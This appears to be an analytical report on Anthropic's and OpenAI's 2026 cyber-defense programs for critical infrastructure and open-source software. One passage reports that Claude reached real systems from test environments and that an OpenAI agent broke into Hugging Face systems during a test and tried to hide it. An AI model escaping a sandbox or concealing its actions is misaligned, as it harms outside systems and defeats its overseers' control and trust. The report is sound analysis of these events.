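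In August OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers much the same tasks as Anthropic's Defense Access, and Red covers advanced authorized testing. The biggest difference from Defense Access is that OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for Blue users and relaxes them only for Red users. A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. A lone researcher can therefore use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer safeguards, but can get fewer safeguards from OpenAI only on older models.

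OpenAI also asks more of individuals, who need a physical security key to log in. Its rules are harder for a contractor to interpret. OpenAI allows tests on systems whose owner has given explicit permission, but it prohibits using Daybreak in services for customers and refers companies that offer such services to a separate partner program. The water utility's contractor would have to ask which rule applies.

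On September 3, OpenAI announced a $1 billion commitment to organizations that defend essential services. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the commitment consists of subsidized access to its models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, wrote that the company had pledged to "spend" this sum on subsidizing access, which could give the impression of a billion dollars in cash.

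Like the $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, this presumably costs the company less than the announced amount. How much defenders receive will depend on how many apply and qualify. OpenAI warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that filling in the form guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

Some of the support goes beyond credits. Coker reported on a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of US public bodies with security. The pilot combines Daybreak access with training and hands-on help for a first group that includes water systems. This may help a small utility more than free credits, which are of little use without someone who knows how to use them. OpenAI also promised Blue access at half price to every verified government entity, which may include city-owned water utilities.

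### The dispute over access

Many technology companies want more defenders to have these models soon. On August 27, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter that the time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks was running out. They asked AI developers to provide responsible access and help using it, especially for critical infrastructure. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). By September 1 there were more than 200 signatories, according to *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary which noted that the letter set no binding targets.

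The companies argue that attackers will get comparable models anyway, so the head start is useful only if defenders have them first. Several signatories sell the models or products built on them, so they have a commercial interest in wider access. But the industrial companies that complained in May about being left out of Project Glasswing also wanted wider access, and they wanted it as customers.

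Anthropic itself argued for caution in early June, a week before it released Fable 5. It wrote that safeguards have to be strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow helpful work, and that no developer it knew of had managed both. The US government went further that month with its short-lived export controls.

The CVP is a compromise between these positions because it relaxes the safeguards only for people Anthropic has checked. Attackers also have a harder time using their usual cover story of authorized security work, since CVP members have to support that claim with documents rather than just state it in a prompt.

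Identity checks are less effective against someone who steals a verified member's account or bribes an employee. They can also fail because of technical errors. OpenAI found one in its verification process, removed some individuals' Blue access, and asked them to apply again. It doesn't say whether the error had let in anyone who should have been refused.

Anthropic also considers where an applicant operates and whom it serves. It said in October that it weighs the risk that somebody could force an organization to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria will exclude some real defenders for reasons they can't change. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, including abroad.

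Checking users also can't prevent harm that no user intended. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached real systems from test environments in three cases. That month, an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test and tried to hide what it had done, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

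If a contractor were testing a water plant on a copy of its network, a similar accident could let the model reach the real pumps. Anthropic requires limits on outside connections for Red Team and Specialized Access, which would make this less likely. Defense Access includes the same models and lets users check whether vulnerabilities are real. Yet Anthropic does not require the limits for that tier, though a careful contractor would set them up anyway.

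## October 8, 2026: the program for critical infrastructure

The Critical Infrastructure Defense Program (CIDP) reaches utilities through companies that already protect them. Anthropic supplies these companies with its most capable models, on-site engineers and research on what attackers are doing. The companies then find and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems, according to *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026).

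Anthropic said it would start the program with "a small cohort of providers" to learn which strategies work best, and acknowledged that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*).

### What Anthropic supplies

At least five of the eleven partners already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had it from the start, and Dragos, Hitachi and Nozomi Networks got it later. Glasswing partners began by searching open-source code and their own products and networks. The CIDP extends this work to customers' systems, where the partner can't decide when to switch off a machine.

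The engineers presumably help partners set up the models for this kind of work, while the partners' own staff know the equipment. Anthropic and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had divided the work this way when they tested Claude on a model water plant.

The threat research could fill a gap that critics pointed out in 2025, when Anthropic shared traces of the Chinese espionage group only with organizations that had an agreement with Anthropic. If Anthropic now gives such information to a company that monitors industrial networks, the company can add it to its product, which will then alert every utility that uses it when the same attacker appears.

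### The eleven founding partners

| Type of company | Founding partners | Usual work for operators |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancies | Accenture, Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte, PwC | advise on security and run security projects |
| General security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | sell products that detect and block intruders, mostly in office networks |
| OT security companies | Dragos, Insane Cyber, Nozomi Networks | monitor industrial networks and investigate break-ins there |
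| Equipment makers | Hitachi, Rockwell Automation | build industrial equipment and maintain its software |

Hitachi has said the most about its role. It will join the program's working groups and share its knowledge of OT, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic signs CrowdStrike, Hitachi and 9 more to defend power and water*. In June, Hitachi (2026) had announced that its security center would use Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities in the software it builds for infrastructure, including energy systems. In July, after a trial of frontier AI, Hitachi quoted the center's head, Hiroaki Koiwa, as saying that AI can analyze large amounts of software quickly but people are still essential for final assessments and decisions about risk.

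Nozomi Networks says it will contribute more than a decade of experience in OT security and help operators use AI safely and effectively. The company had already warned that AI was finding flaws faster than organizations could respond (Willing, 2026, *Nozomi Networks Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

When it joined Glasswing, Dragos said the new tool would add to its existing research, not replace it. Its chief executive argued in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) that industrial companies were adopting AI faster than they were learning to monitor their plants. He wanted them to find out what was happening on their industrial networks first, and to set strict rules for using AI. The advice suits Dragos' business, but it is also sensible, because a utility that doesn't know which controllers it owns can't tell which newly discovered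 flaws affect it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had named three equipment makers as apparently missing from Glasswing: Rockwell, Siemens and Schneider Electric. Of these, only Rockwell is a founding partner of the CIDP, although the US government's August warning concerned Siemens controllers. Siemens may have access to Mythos some other way, but a CIDP partner that finds a flaw in a Siemens controller still has to report it to Siemens and wait for a patch.

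No utility is a founding partner either. The program therefore depends on the partners to know what operators can realistically do with the findings.

### Why plants are slow to patch

Industrial controllers can stay in service for decades, so many date from a time when nobody expected outsiders to reach them. Rockwell Automation says in an advertisement for its security service that many older systems were never designed with security in mind and that ordinary IT tools often fail to protect aging plants. Many older controllers obey any correctly written command without checking who sent it. An attacker who can reach such a controller doesn't need to find a bug in its code, and the manufacturer would have to redesign how its devices communicate to fix the problem.

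Even when a patch exists, installing it usually interrupts the process. Staff stop the controller, load the new firmware (the software built into the device), check that the program that runs the pump is still there, and restart everything. If the update fails, staff may have to run the pump by hand until someone finds a replacement controller.

Staff also have to test the patch before they install it. A controller often runs through its program many times a second. A patch that changes the timing, or what the controller does when it restarts, could make a pump stop too abruptly. In a long water pipe, this can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. For a useful test, staff need the same type of controller running the same program, and preferably a real pump. If the equipment also protects workers from injury, the operator may have to repeat formal safety checks.

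The operator also depends on the manufacturer for patches, because operators usually don't have the controller's source code. Claude can look for flaws in compiled software without the source code and may be able to suggest a fix. But many newer controllers accept only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, so the operator can't install a fix the manufacturer hasn't signed. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting an old model, the operator may have to replace the device or find another way to protect it.

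### From November to April at the water utility

The hypothetical water utility with the forty pumps faces all of these difficulties between the manufacturer's patch in November and the utility's planned shutdown in April. If its security company is a CIDP partner, that company can try to patch some controllers early, isolate them from other computers, or monitor the network for attacks.

Six of the pumps have a backup, so the utility can switch them off one at a time and patch them in November. The other 34 have no backup and must wait. Claude can compare the old firmware with the new and report whether the manufacturer changed only the length check or also something that affects the pumps. It can also draft a test plan and search the utility's records to list the controllers that need the patch. But it can't tell from the code how an old pump with a worn valve will behave when its controller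 restarts. An engineer has to try the patch on a spare controller, then on one of the six pumps with a backup, and watch what happens.

To protect those 34, the security company could isolate the controllers behind a firewall that lets only the control room's computer send them messages. An intruder on an office computer could then no longer reach the pumps directly. Before setting up the firewall, someone has to work out which computers communicate with the controllers and why. Claude can help by reading weeks of network records and proposing a set of rules in an afternoon.

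The records may be incomplete. Perhaps a maintenance contractor connects a laptop twice a year, or the utility has an emergency control room that nobody has used since the last flood. If neither appears in the records, Claude's rules will block both, so the utility's staff have to check the rules before they take effect. Isolation also fails if the intruder takes over the control room's computer, whose traffic the firewall still allows.

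The security company could also monitor the network. The dangerous message is recognizable because its stated length doesn't match its real length. Claude can write a rule that raises an alarm whenever such a message appears, and test it on recorded traffic to see how often it gives false alarms. Monitoring doesn't change anything on the pumps, so the utility can start right away if it has equipment that monitors the industrial network, which many small utilities probably don't have.

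An alarm doesn't stop the message, though. The pump may stop a fraction of a second later, and someone has to be awake to notice the alarm, drive to the pump house and restart the pump. Claude could suggest what to do, but a utility may have only two technicians to do the work.

The best plan is probably to patch the controllers on the six pumps that have backups, isolate all forty controllers, and monitor the network until April. Claude might reduce the analysis from weeks to days, which would give the utility its firewall and alarm sooner. The utility would still have to wait until April to patch the other 34 controllers. It should keep the firewall after that, because if the controllers are the older kind, they will still obey an ordinary stop command from any computer that can reach them.

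### Help for state and local governments

The critical infrastructure part of the Cyber Mission includes government systems. Anthropic's program for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments started in June 2026. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reported that the company had committed up to $15 million in Claude credits. Smaller governments could apply for up to $100,000 each. Anthropic also considered extra places for large local bodies, including the special districts that run power, water, transit and ports. A public water utility might therefore get help directly instead of through a CIDP partner.

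The participants learn in groups. Anthropic's engineers give weekly training and support, and the company supplies written procedures and ready-made workflows for Claude.

GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) said the group would have at most 100 members. If all 100 received the maximum for smaller governments, they would use $10 million of the $15 million. But StateScoop reported that more groups would follow during the summer, so the limit may have applied only to the first.

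GovTech and StateScoop disagree about the models. GovTech's headline says the program offers Mythos, while StateScoop says that participants would use publicly available products such as Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code, and that the program was separate from Glasswing. StateScoop is more likely to be right, because it names the products and because Anthropic was still restricting Mythos to a small number of organizations in June. Participants with an Enterprise plan could have benefited from Mythos later, because Claude Security began offering scans with Mythos 5 in August.

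The offer came after the Trump administration had cancelled funding for cybersecurity programs that state and local governments relied on, including a federal grant program. California and Texas joined at the start. TJ White, who heads Texas Cyber Command, said it was still very uncertain how AI would affect cybersecurity, but that attackers would certainly try to use it.

According to Anthropic, one state's security team used the company's products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. Anthropic didn't name the state. StateScoop reported no other results, and it didn't report how serious the flaws were or how many the state had fixed.

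By October, Anthropic was saying it had helped more than half of the states, which means at least 26. Constantin writes that the company had given these states models and technical support, while Johnson writes that it had offered them. If Johnson's wording is exact, some states may have declined. Neither explains how much help a state had to receive to be counted, so one agency scanning a single program might be enough.

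Johnson adds that Anthropic had made the same offer to large operators of critical infrastructure, for scanning and patching code, responding to break-ins and staging trial attacks. So the company works directly with some operators, though apparently only large ones.

On October 27, Anthropic made continued use cheaper for governments. *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, for a 40% discount that also covers state, local, tribal and territorial governments. A town that had used up $100,000 in credits could buy the same amount of use again for $60,000. There is no minimum purchase. About 500 US government organizations use Claude, but that count includes all kinds of work, so it doesn't show how many have improved their security.

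### Who pays for the program

Johnson wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had started programs that provide their technology to businesses and governments "free of charge" for defensive security. Sabin reported that Anthropic had not specified whether CIDP partners would get free access to its models or who would cover the computing costs, and Constantin repeated this the next day.

Sabin's account is more reliable than Johnson's, which described the two companies' security programs in general. Even for those programs, "free of charge" is too broad, because Glasswing partners have to pay once their credits run out, and individuals in the Cyber Verification Program pay extra to use Mythos. Of the two parts of the Cyber Mission, only OSS Scanner is known to be free.

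Anthropic had announced amounts for Glasswing, the state and local program and its open-source fund, but neither Sabin nor Johnson gives one for the CIDP. Anthropic may expect the partners to pay, or it may be negotiating with each separately.

The cost of computing matters less when it can be spread over many customers. Suppose a search for flaws uses 200 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. At the price Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview, this would cost $6,250. If Rockwell spends that on the software of a controller it has sold to a thousand plants, the cost is $6.25 per plant. If a consultancy spends it on one small utility's network, it will probably bill that utility for the whole amount, plus the wages of the people who check the results.

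The cheapest way to help small utilities would therefore be to work on widely used equipment, but they may still need someone to pay for help with their own networks. On October 21, Accenture, Dragos and the cybersecurity training organization SANS Institute announced a foundation for this purpose, with about $10 million in initial funding and services. The foundation will offer up to 500 under-resourced water, electricity and gas utilities free technology, training and help with installation, an average of about $20,000 each if it reaches all 500. Accenture and Dragos are both CIDP partners, but nothing in the announcement's summary connects the foundation to the program or to Claude.

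### Testing fixes and measuring success

Sabin also found it unclear how partners would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. The two equipment makers can test patches on their own devices before sending them out. A partner could also borrow a model plant or build a copy of part of a customer's network. Each method covers only the equipment in the test setup, and plants that bought the same controller may have connected it to different machines, so the first installation at a real plant will often be part of the test. Neither Sabin nor Johnson reports who would be liable if an installation went wrong.

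They also don't mention a target for judging the program. The number of vulnerabilities found would be the easiest to count, but Glasswing has already shown that a program can find many vulnerabilities while most remain unrepaired. The water utility's security company, for example, could report at the end of November that the one known flaw has a patch, that 6 of 40 controllers have installed it, or that all 40 are behind a firewall. All three would be true, but the first would give the least information about whether an attacker could stop the pumps.

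A better measure would be the time from when a flaw is discovered until every affected controller has a patch or some other working protection. Partners would need their customers' cooperation to collect this data, and utilities may not want to disclose how long they were exposed. Anthropic could publish combined figures without naming anyone, as it did for Glasswing.

### The first two months

When the program started, Anthropic said that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities and help customers do the same. That work began before the CIDP, so it isn't a result of it. Sabin, who reported the claim, didn't name the partners or say how many vulnerabilities they had fixed.

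In early December, Anthropic's Security page listed only one post newer than the launch, a joint statement about cryptography. No results from the CIDP have appeared there or in the news coverage, though the page is incomplete because the Frontier Red Team publishes some of its work elsewhere. Anthropic had published Glasswing's first results after 45 days, and by December 4 the CIDP had been running for 57. A slower start is understandable, given how long plants wait for a shutdown. If the program is working, the earliest signs will probably be patches from Rockwell and Hitachi, or new alarms in Dragos and Nozomi products.

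The OT industry has been asking for more than better AI models. On November 17, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* made 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security industry. The coalition wants the government to make AI defenses easier to use in industrial plants. It also wants stronger basic security, which many plants would need even if attackers had no AI.

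## October 8, 2026: free scans for open-source software

OSS Scanner, the other part of the Cyber Mission, sends Claude's findings to open-source maintainers before any person has checked them. Anthropic launched it because checking had become the slowest step in its own searches for flaws. By October 8, its models had reported more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. Some of that software runs inside industrial equipment, so delays in reviewing and fixing its flaws can also leave a water utility exposed.

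### The route with human review

Projects that don't join OSS Scanner normally get reports only after a review. Claude's finding goes on a list of candidates, and Anthropic passes it to one of six outside security firms. The firm triages it and writes a report for the maintainer. Serious flaws get priority. Anthropic publishes the totals on its disclosure dashboard. These are the counts for November 2, 2026:

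| Stage | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 63.4% of all 5,087 reports |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
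| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

The firms confirmed nearly every candidate they reviewed, so false findings explain little of the delay. A bigger cause is that they hadn't yet reviewed 31,590 candidates, or five out of six. Anthropic had also reported fewer than a third of the flaws that the firms confirmed. Somebody had already reported some of the others, but Anthropic says limited capacity has held up many more. Anthropic also considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending another, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

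Anthropic's 94.2% figure for confirmed flaws includes bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainer probably won't fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. The firms make this judgment before the maintainers see the report, and Anthropic acknowledges that the firms may sometimes be wrong. It calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

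By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 (6.1%). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 (12.4%). The share patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported an average of about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three.

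Although the share was low, maintainers had replied to most of the other reports in the November total. Some of the reports in that total were only days old.

### What changed in October

The firms fell further behind during October. From the start of the month to November 2, Claude added at least 8,000 candidates, while the firms reviewed fewer than 400. The share of candidates they had reviewed fell from about 21% to 17%.

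The number of unreviewed reports fell in the same period. On October 8, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 of them to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By November the count was 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reports because they duplicated its other findings, and also removed some findings it had withdrawn. If that accounts for the whole drop, about a third of October's unreviewed reports were duplicates or withdrawn findings.

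Removing the 1,654 known duplicates from the total also raises the share of reports that maintainers had patched by November from about 9% to 12.4%. The May total may contain duplicates that Anthropic hadn't yet noticed, so it is hard to tell how much the share has improved since May.

Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate in its ledger, the public list of individual findings, as a bug that Anthropic itself found twice. Bugs that were already known are listed as "withdrawn", and the ledger had only 419 withdrawn entries of all kinds. By these definitions, VulnCheck, the security company that criticized Glasswing's results in November, was wrong to take the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. But VulnCheck is right that OSS Scanner moves work to maintainers, who may now have to notice for themselves that two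 reports describe the same bug.

VulnCheck's figure of 217 fixes also comes from the ledger. The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, almost the same as the dashboard's 5,087. The ledger therefore presumably still lists about 400 patched flaws as disclosed rather than fixed, and 629 is the better figure for fixes. Poireault compares the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, but maintainers could hardly have fixed the more than 30,000 that nobody had reported to them.

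VulnCheck also counted 442 CVE entries that it could attribute to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited only two of the flaws, including a critical one in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. VulnCheck concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. That may be true, but the number would also be low if flaws were fixed before attackers found them.

### From a patched library to a safer pump

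"Patched" on the dashboard means only that the project's maintainers have fixed their own code. With industrial equipment, the fix often has to go through the manufacturer before users can install it.

For example, Claude found a high-severity flaw in open62541, code that industrial machines use to exchange data. The flaw is in how the software handles tables of values. A message containing a table also gives its dimensions, such as 3 rows by 4 columns, and the software multiplies them to check that they match the number of values. If the dimensions are very large, the product can be too big for the space the program reserves for it.

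For instance, a program that stores the result in 32 bits would calculate 65,536 times 65,537 as 65,536, because it starts again from zero at about 4.3 billion. A message with 65,536 values would then pass the check even though its dimensions were false. An attacker could use an error of this kind in open62541 to make the program write to memory it should never touch. The dashboard lists the flaw under two CVE numbers, so anyone who counts those numbers will count it twice.

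Suppose the hypothetical water utility's forty pump controllers use open62541. After the maintainers fix the flaw, the controllers' manufacturer has to notice the fix, add it to its firmware, and test and sign the new version. The utility then has to install that version, which for the 34 pumps without a backup means waiting for the April shutdown. Anthropic would count the flaw as patched once the maintainers had fixed it. The utility might not know the flaw affected it unless the manufacturer had published a list of the open-source components in its controllers.

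Claude also found a critical flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. The flaw let an attacker forge a common type of certificate that devices use to check who they are communicating with. Equipment from many manufacturers can contain wolfSSL, and each manufacturer has to pass on the fix.

### How a project joins

OSS Scanner follows the example of OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source projects by feeding them random input. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service accepts established projects that are important to infrastructure or users' security. Anthropic considers how exposed the software is to network attacks, how many people and other projects depend on it, and the project's age, license and frequency of updates. Brand-new projects and forks (modified copies of other projects) usually don't qualify. A library like open62541 would be a strong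 candidate, because it processes messages from a network and equipment makers build it into their products.

A core maintainer applies by proposing a change to Anthropic's public list of projects on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. An application at the end of October was numbered 1191. GitHub numbers proposed changes and problem reports in one sequence, so fewer projects than that had applied, but interest in the first three weeks seems to have been high.

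Anthropic then scans the project on its own machines and emails the maintainers a bundle of reports. Each report explains a suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, and some suggest a fix, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Later scans look for flaws in new code and for older ones that Claude missed. How often they happen depends partly on demand and on how widely people use the project.

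Maintainers can tell Anthropic what to test, how to rate severity and which inputs an attacker might control. Information about inputs can prevent many pointless reports. For example, if a malformed settings file crashes a program but only the owner can edit that file, the crash is a bug and not a vulnerability, and Claude may not be able to tell from the code who can edit the file.

Unreviewed findings have no mandatory disclosure deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its usual process, a 90-day period may begin when it informs the maintainers. Pogorelec reported this in October, before Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for 2027, so findings it confirms that year will presumably get less time.

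Without a deadline, maintainers can deal with the worst flaws first. But a real flaw can also stay in the code indefinitely, and anyone with a similar model can find it again. Projects can pause the reports, or leave the service and go back to receiving only reviewed reports.

Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws and want to do more. That is sensible, but it excludes many of the projects that need help most. A project with two volunteers and fifty verified reports waiting needs people to write patches, and wouldn't benefit from getting another forty reports sooner.

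### The accuracy check

Without human review, much depends on how often Claude is wrong. Penetration testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had made in 48 projects. Pogorelec reports the results that Anthropic published:

| Testers' judgment | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met Anthropic's standard for disclosure | 85 | 88% |
| Real, but already known or a repeat of another finding | 11 | 11% |
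| Invalid | 1 | 1% |

Of the 97 findings, 96 described a real flaw, but a maintainer would have learned something new from only 85. One error in 97 is an excellent result, though the sample is small. Even if it were random, the true share of invalid findings could be as high as about 6%. Pogorelec doesn't name the testers or say who hired them.

The check covered only findings rated high or critical, so it gives no error rate for medium- and low-severity findings, which can make up most or all of what a project receives. It also can't measure how many flaws the scanner missed. The testers judged the findings by Anthropic's standard, but what counts as a vulnerability varies between projects.

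### What curl received

The best public record of a full set of reports is *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), written by the lead developer of curl, a program and library that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. On November 5, after the project had joined, curl's maintainers received an email with the subject line "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". Anthropic's analysis had rated one of them medium and 44 low. The set also included 23 ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote on November 18.

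The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the flaw the report described.

Claude therefore found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the cases were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. In this bundle, 80% of the reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl had received from all sources earlier in the year. Part of the difference is due to curl having recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability.

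These results don't contradict the accuracy check, because none of the 45 findings was rated high or critical. They do show that the check is of little use for judging a project whose remaining flaws are minor. VulnCheck questioned Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate using an early count from curl, taken when the maintainers had assessed only 25 of 34 published reports. But that rate comes from firms that concentrate on serious flaws and count a bug as valid even if the maintainer won't fix it. Curl's maintainers applied a much stricter test, and the findings they assessed were much less serious.

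Some of the reported bugs had never affected a user, and Stenberg calls them more theoretical and often less important for that reason. This is reasonable for ordinary bugs, since fixing a crash that never happens does little for anyone. It is less so for vulnerabilities, because attackers deliberately send input that no normal user would.

### The work for maintainers

Stenberg wrote a small script to turn the reports into entries in curl's public bug tracker, but he still had to do much of the work by hand. He spread the entries over several days to avoid overwhelming the team. He complained that the reports were too long, even for simple problems, and that people still write much better ones. A few of the suggested patches were almost ready to use, but more often a maintainer had to work through the report and write the fix. As of November 18, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

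Curl made the reports public so that anyone could help assess them and write fixes. That is reasonable for trivial bugs, but a project would have to keep a critical finding private, so fewer people could help.

The same bundle could be a serious burden for a smaller project. Suppose two volunteers maintain a library that controllers use, and each has five hours a week for it. If every report takes two hours to read and test, 45 reports will take them nine weeks. If they confirm five vulnerabilities, as curl did, that is an average of 18 hours of checking per vulnerability before they start on a patch.

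The OpenSSL project, whose encryption software is used across much of the internet, had a better experience than curl. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the AI reports it received about 18 months earlier were "appalling." Pogorelec quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those people send and sometimes better. Arapov especially liked reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them right away. An exploit also helps with the problem curl had, since it shows what an attacker could do with the flaw. Claude has found at least one critical flaw in OpenSSL.

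Anthropic acknowledged at the launch that reports can overstate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions, and said it couldn't guarantee the scanner would be perfect. Maintainers can try to correct both problems by telling the scanner how to rate flaws and which inputs to distrust, but they have to do this themselves. In November, Poireault asked Anthropic about the wider criticism of its results, but the company did not reply before he published his article.

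Projects also receive vulnerability reports from sources other than OSS Scanner. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) says that more projects on GitHub are opening private channels for these reports, and that researchers are using the channels more than ever. Stenberg expected that if curl had not asked for Anthropic's findings, other people with good models would have found and reported the same flaws one by one. A project that declines the free scans therefore won't necessarily have fewer reports to read.

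In November, Wolf and Cochran (2026) described a different approach by GitHub and Microsoft in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. In a pilot with six open-source projects, the two companies cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to the maintainers. This spared the maintainers the sorting, but someone still has to do all that checking before a maintainer hears of a flaw, which is the problem that led Anthropic to create OSS Scanner.

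Stenberg wrote that curl had willingly joined Anthropic's faster route because bug reports improve the software, but that it would be reasonable to reconsider if the findings remained so trivial.

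## Why Anthropic started with critical infrastructure, and how well its reasons hold

The argument that Anthropic made in its October 8 announcement comes down to five premises:

1. Attackers can misuse AI models to exploit vulnerabilities and carry out cyber operations.
2. State-sponsored groups have spent years gaining footholds in critical systems so that they can disrupt them.
3. Defenders have plenty of experience but too few resources, and the shortage has become more serious.
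4. Finding vulnerabilities has become easier than verifying and fixing them.
5. AI models can help find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them to cut off power or make water unsafe.

Much of this reasoning also supports starting with hospitals. Criminals have attacked them with the help of Claude, and they can't easily switch off their equipment either. The case for starting with infrastructure in particular depends mostly on the footholds and on the harm an outage can do.

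### Misuse of AI models

Attackers do misuse AI models. Anthropic's threat reports describe cases, and its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse over a few months, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Some of the attackers used logins stolen from business customers, and Anthropic says this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. The company was introducing a new monitoring system at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. But the US government had no product to sell, and its August warning about Siemens controllers supports the same claim.

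There is less evidence of AI misuse in attacks on industrial equipment. In Monterrey, Claude got no further than a login page. Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* said the August warning was about AI-generated "exploitation scripts", but the warning described reconnaissance and preparation. The attackers who did disrupt American utilities in 2026 used methods that don't require AI. Misuse of AI is therefore a good reason to expect more attacks on infrastructure, but it explains little of the damage so far.

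### State-sponsored footholds

A foothold is access that an intruder keeps for later use. The best-known examples come from Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure. The intrusions are well established, but their purpose is harder to prove.

In *Fully Operational*, written testimony for a US House hearing, Zetter (2025) explained that sabotage and espionage look almost the same at first. Both kinds of intruder need to get in, study the network and move through it, and a spy can become a saboteur just by adding malicious code or commands. Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, thought Volt Typhoon did not yet appear aimed at disruption but could turn to it. Nate Gleason of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the same hearing that, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the intelligence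 agencies, adversaries were positioning themselves for disruptive or destructive attacks. Anthropic's wording follows the agencies' view.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, described one victim, a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The FBI had told the utility that Volt Typhoon was probably targeting it. The utility used a federally funded grant to install Dragos' monitoring technology and soon found Chinese intruders in its systems. Dragos removed them, and the utility changed its network layout so that they could not use what they had learned. Lee said his company often finds earlier break-ins when it first looks at an industrial network. He has a commercial interest in saying this, because Dragos sells such monitoring, but if he is right, nobody knows how many industrial networks have intruders in them.

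In April 2026, US agencies said that Iran-backed hackers had gone beyond gaining footholds and had disrupted industrial systems, including equipment from Rockwell Automation, now a founding partner of the CIDP. *Iranian Hackers Target Siemens and Schneider Industrial Systems* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the agencies added two more manufacturers to the warning in July.

Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the July warning described a particularly dangerous attack. The hackers broke into one infrastructure operator and reprogrammed its controllers to disable the processes that handled critical shutdowns and alarms. At the hypothetical water utility with the forty pumps, a controller might normally stop a pump that overheats. After a change like this, the pump would keep running until it failed, and the operator's screen would show nothing wrong.

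CISA said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-connected controllers at US water systems in July. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reported that attackers changed passwords and network addresses, and that the attacks led to manual operation and boil-water notices. The figure refers to water systems in the headline but to controllers in the article's summary. One system can have many controllers, so the number of affected systems may be lower. CISA was not certain who was responsible, although reports pointed to an Iranian group.

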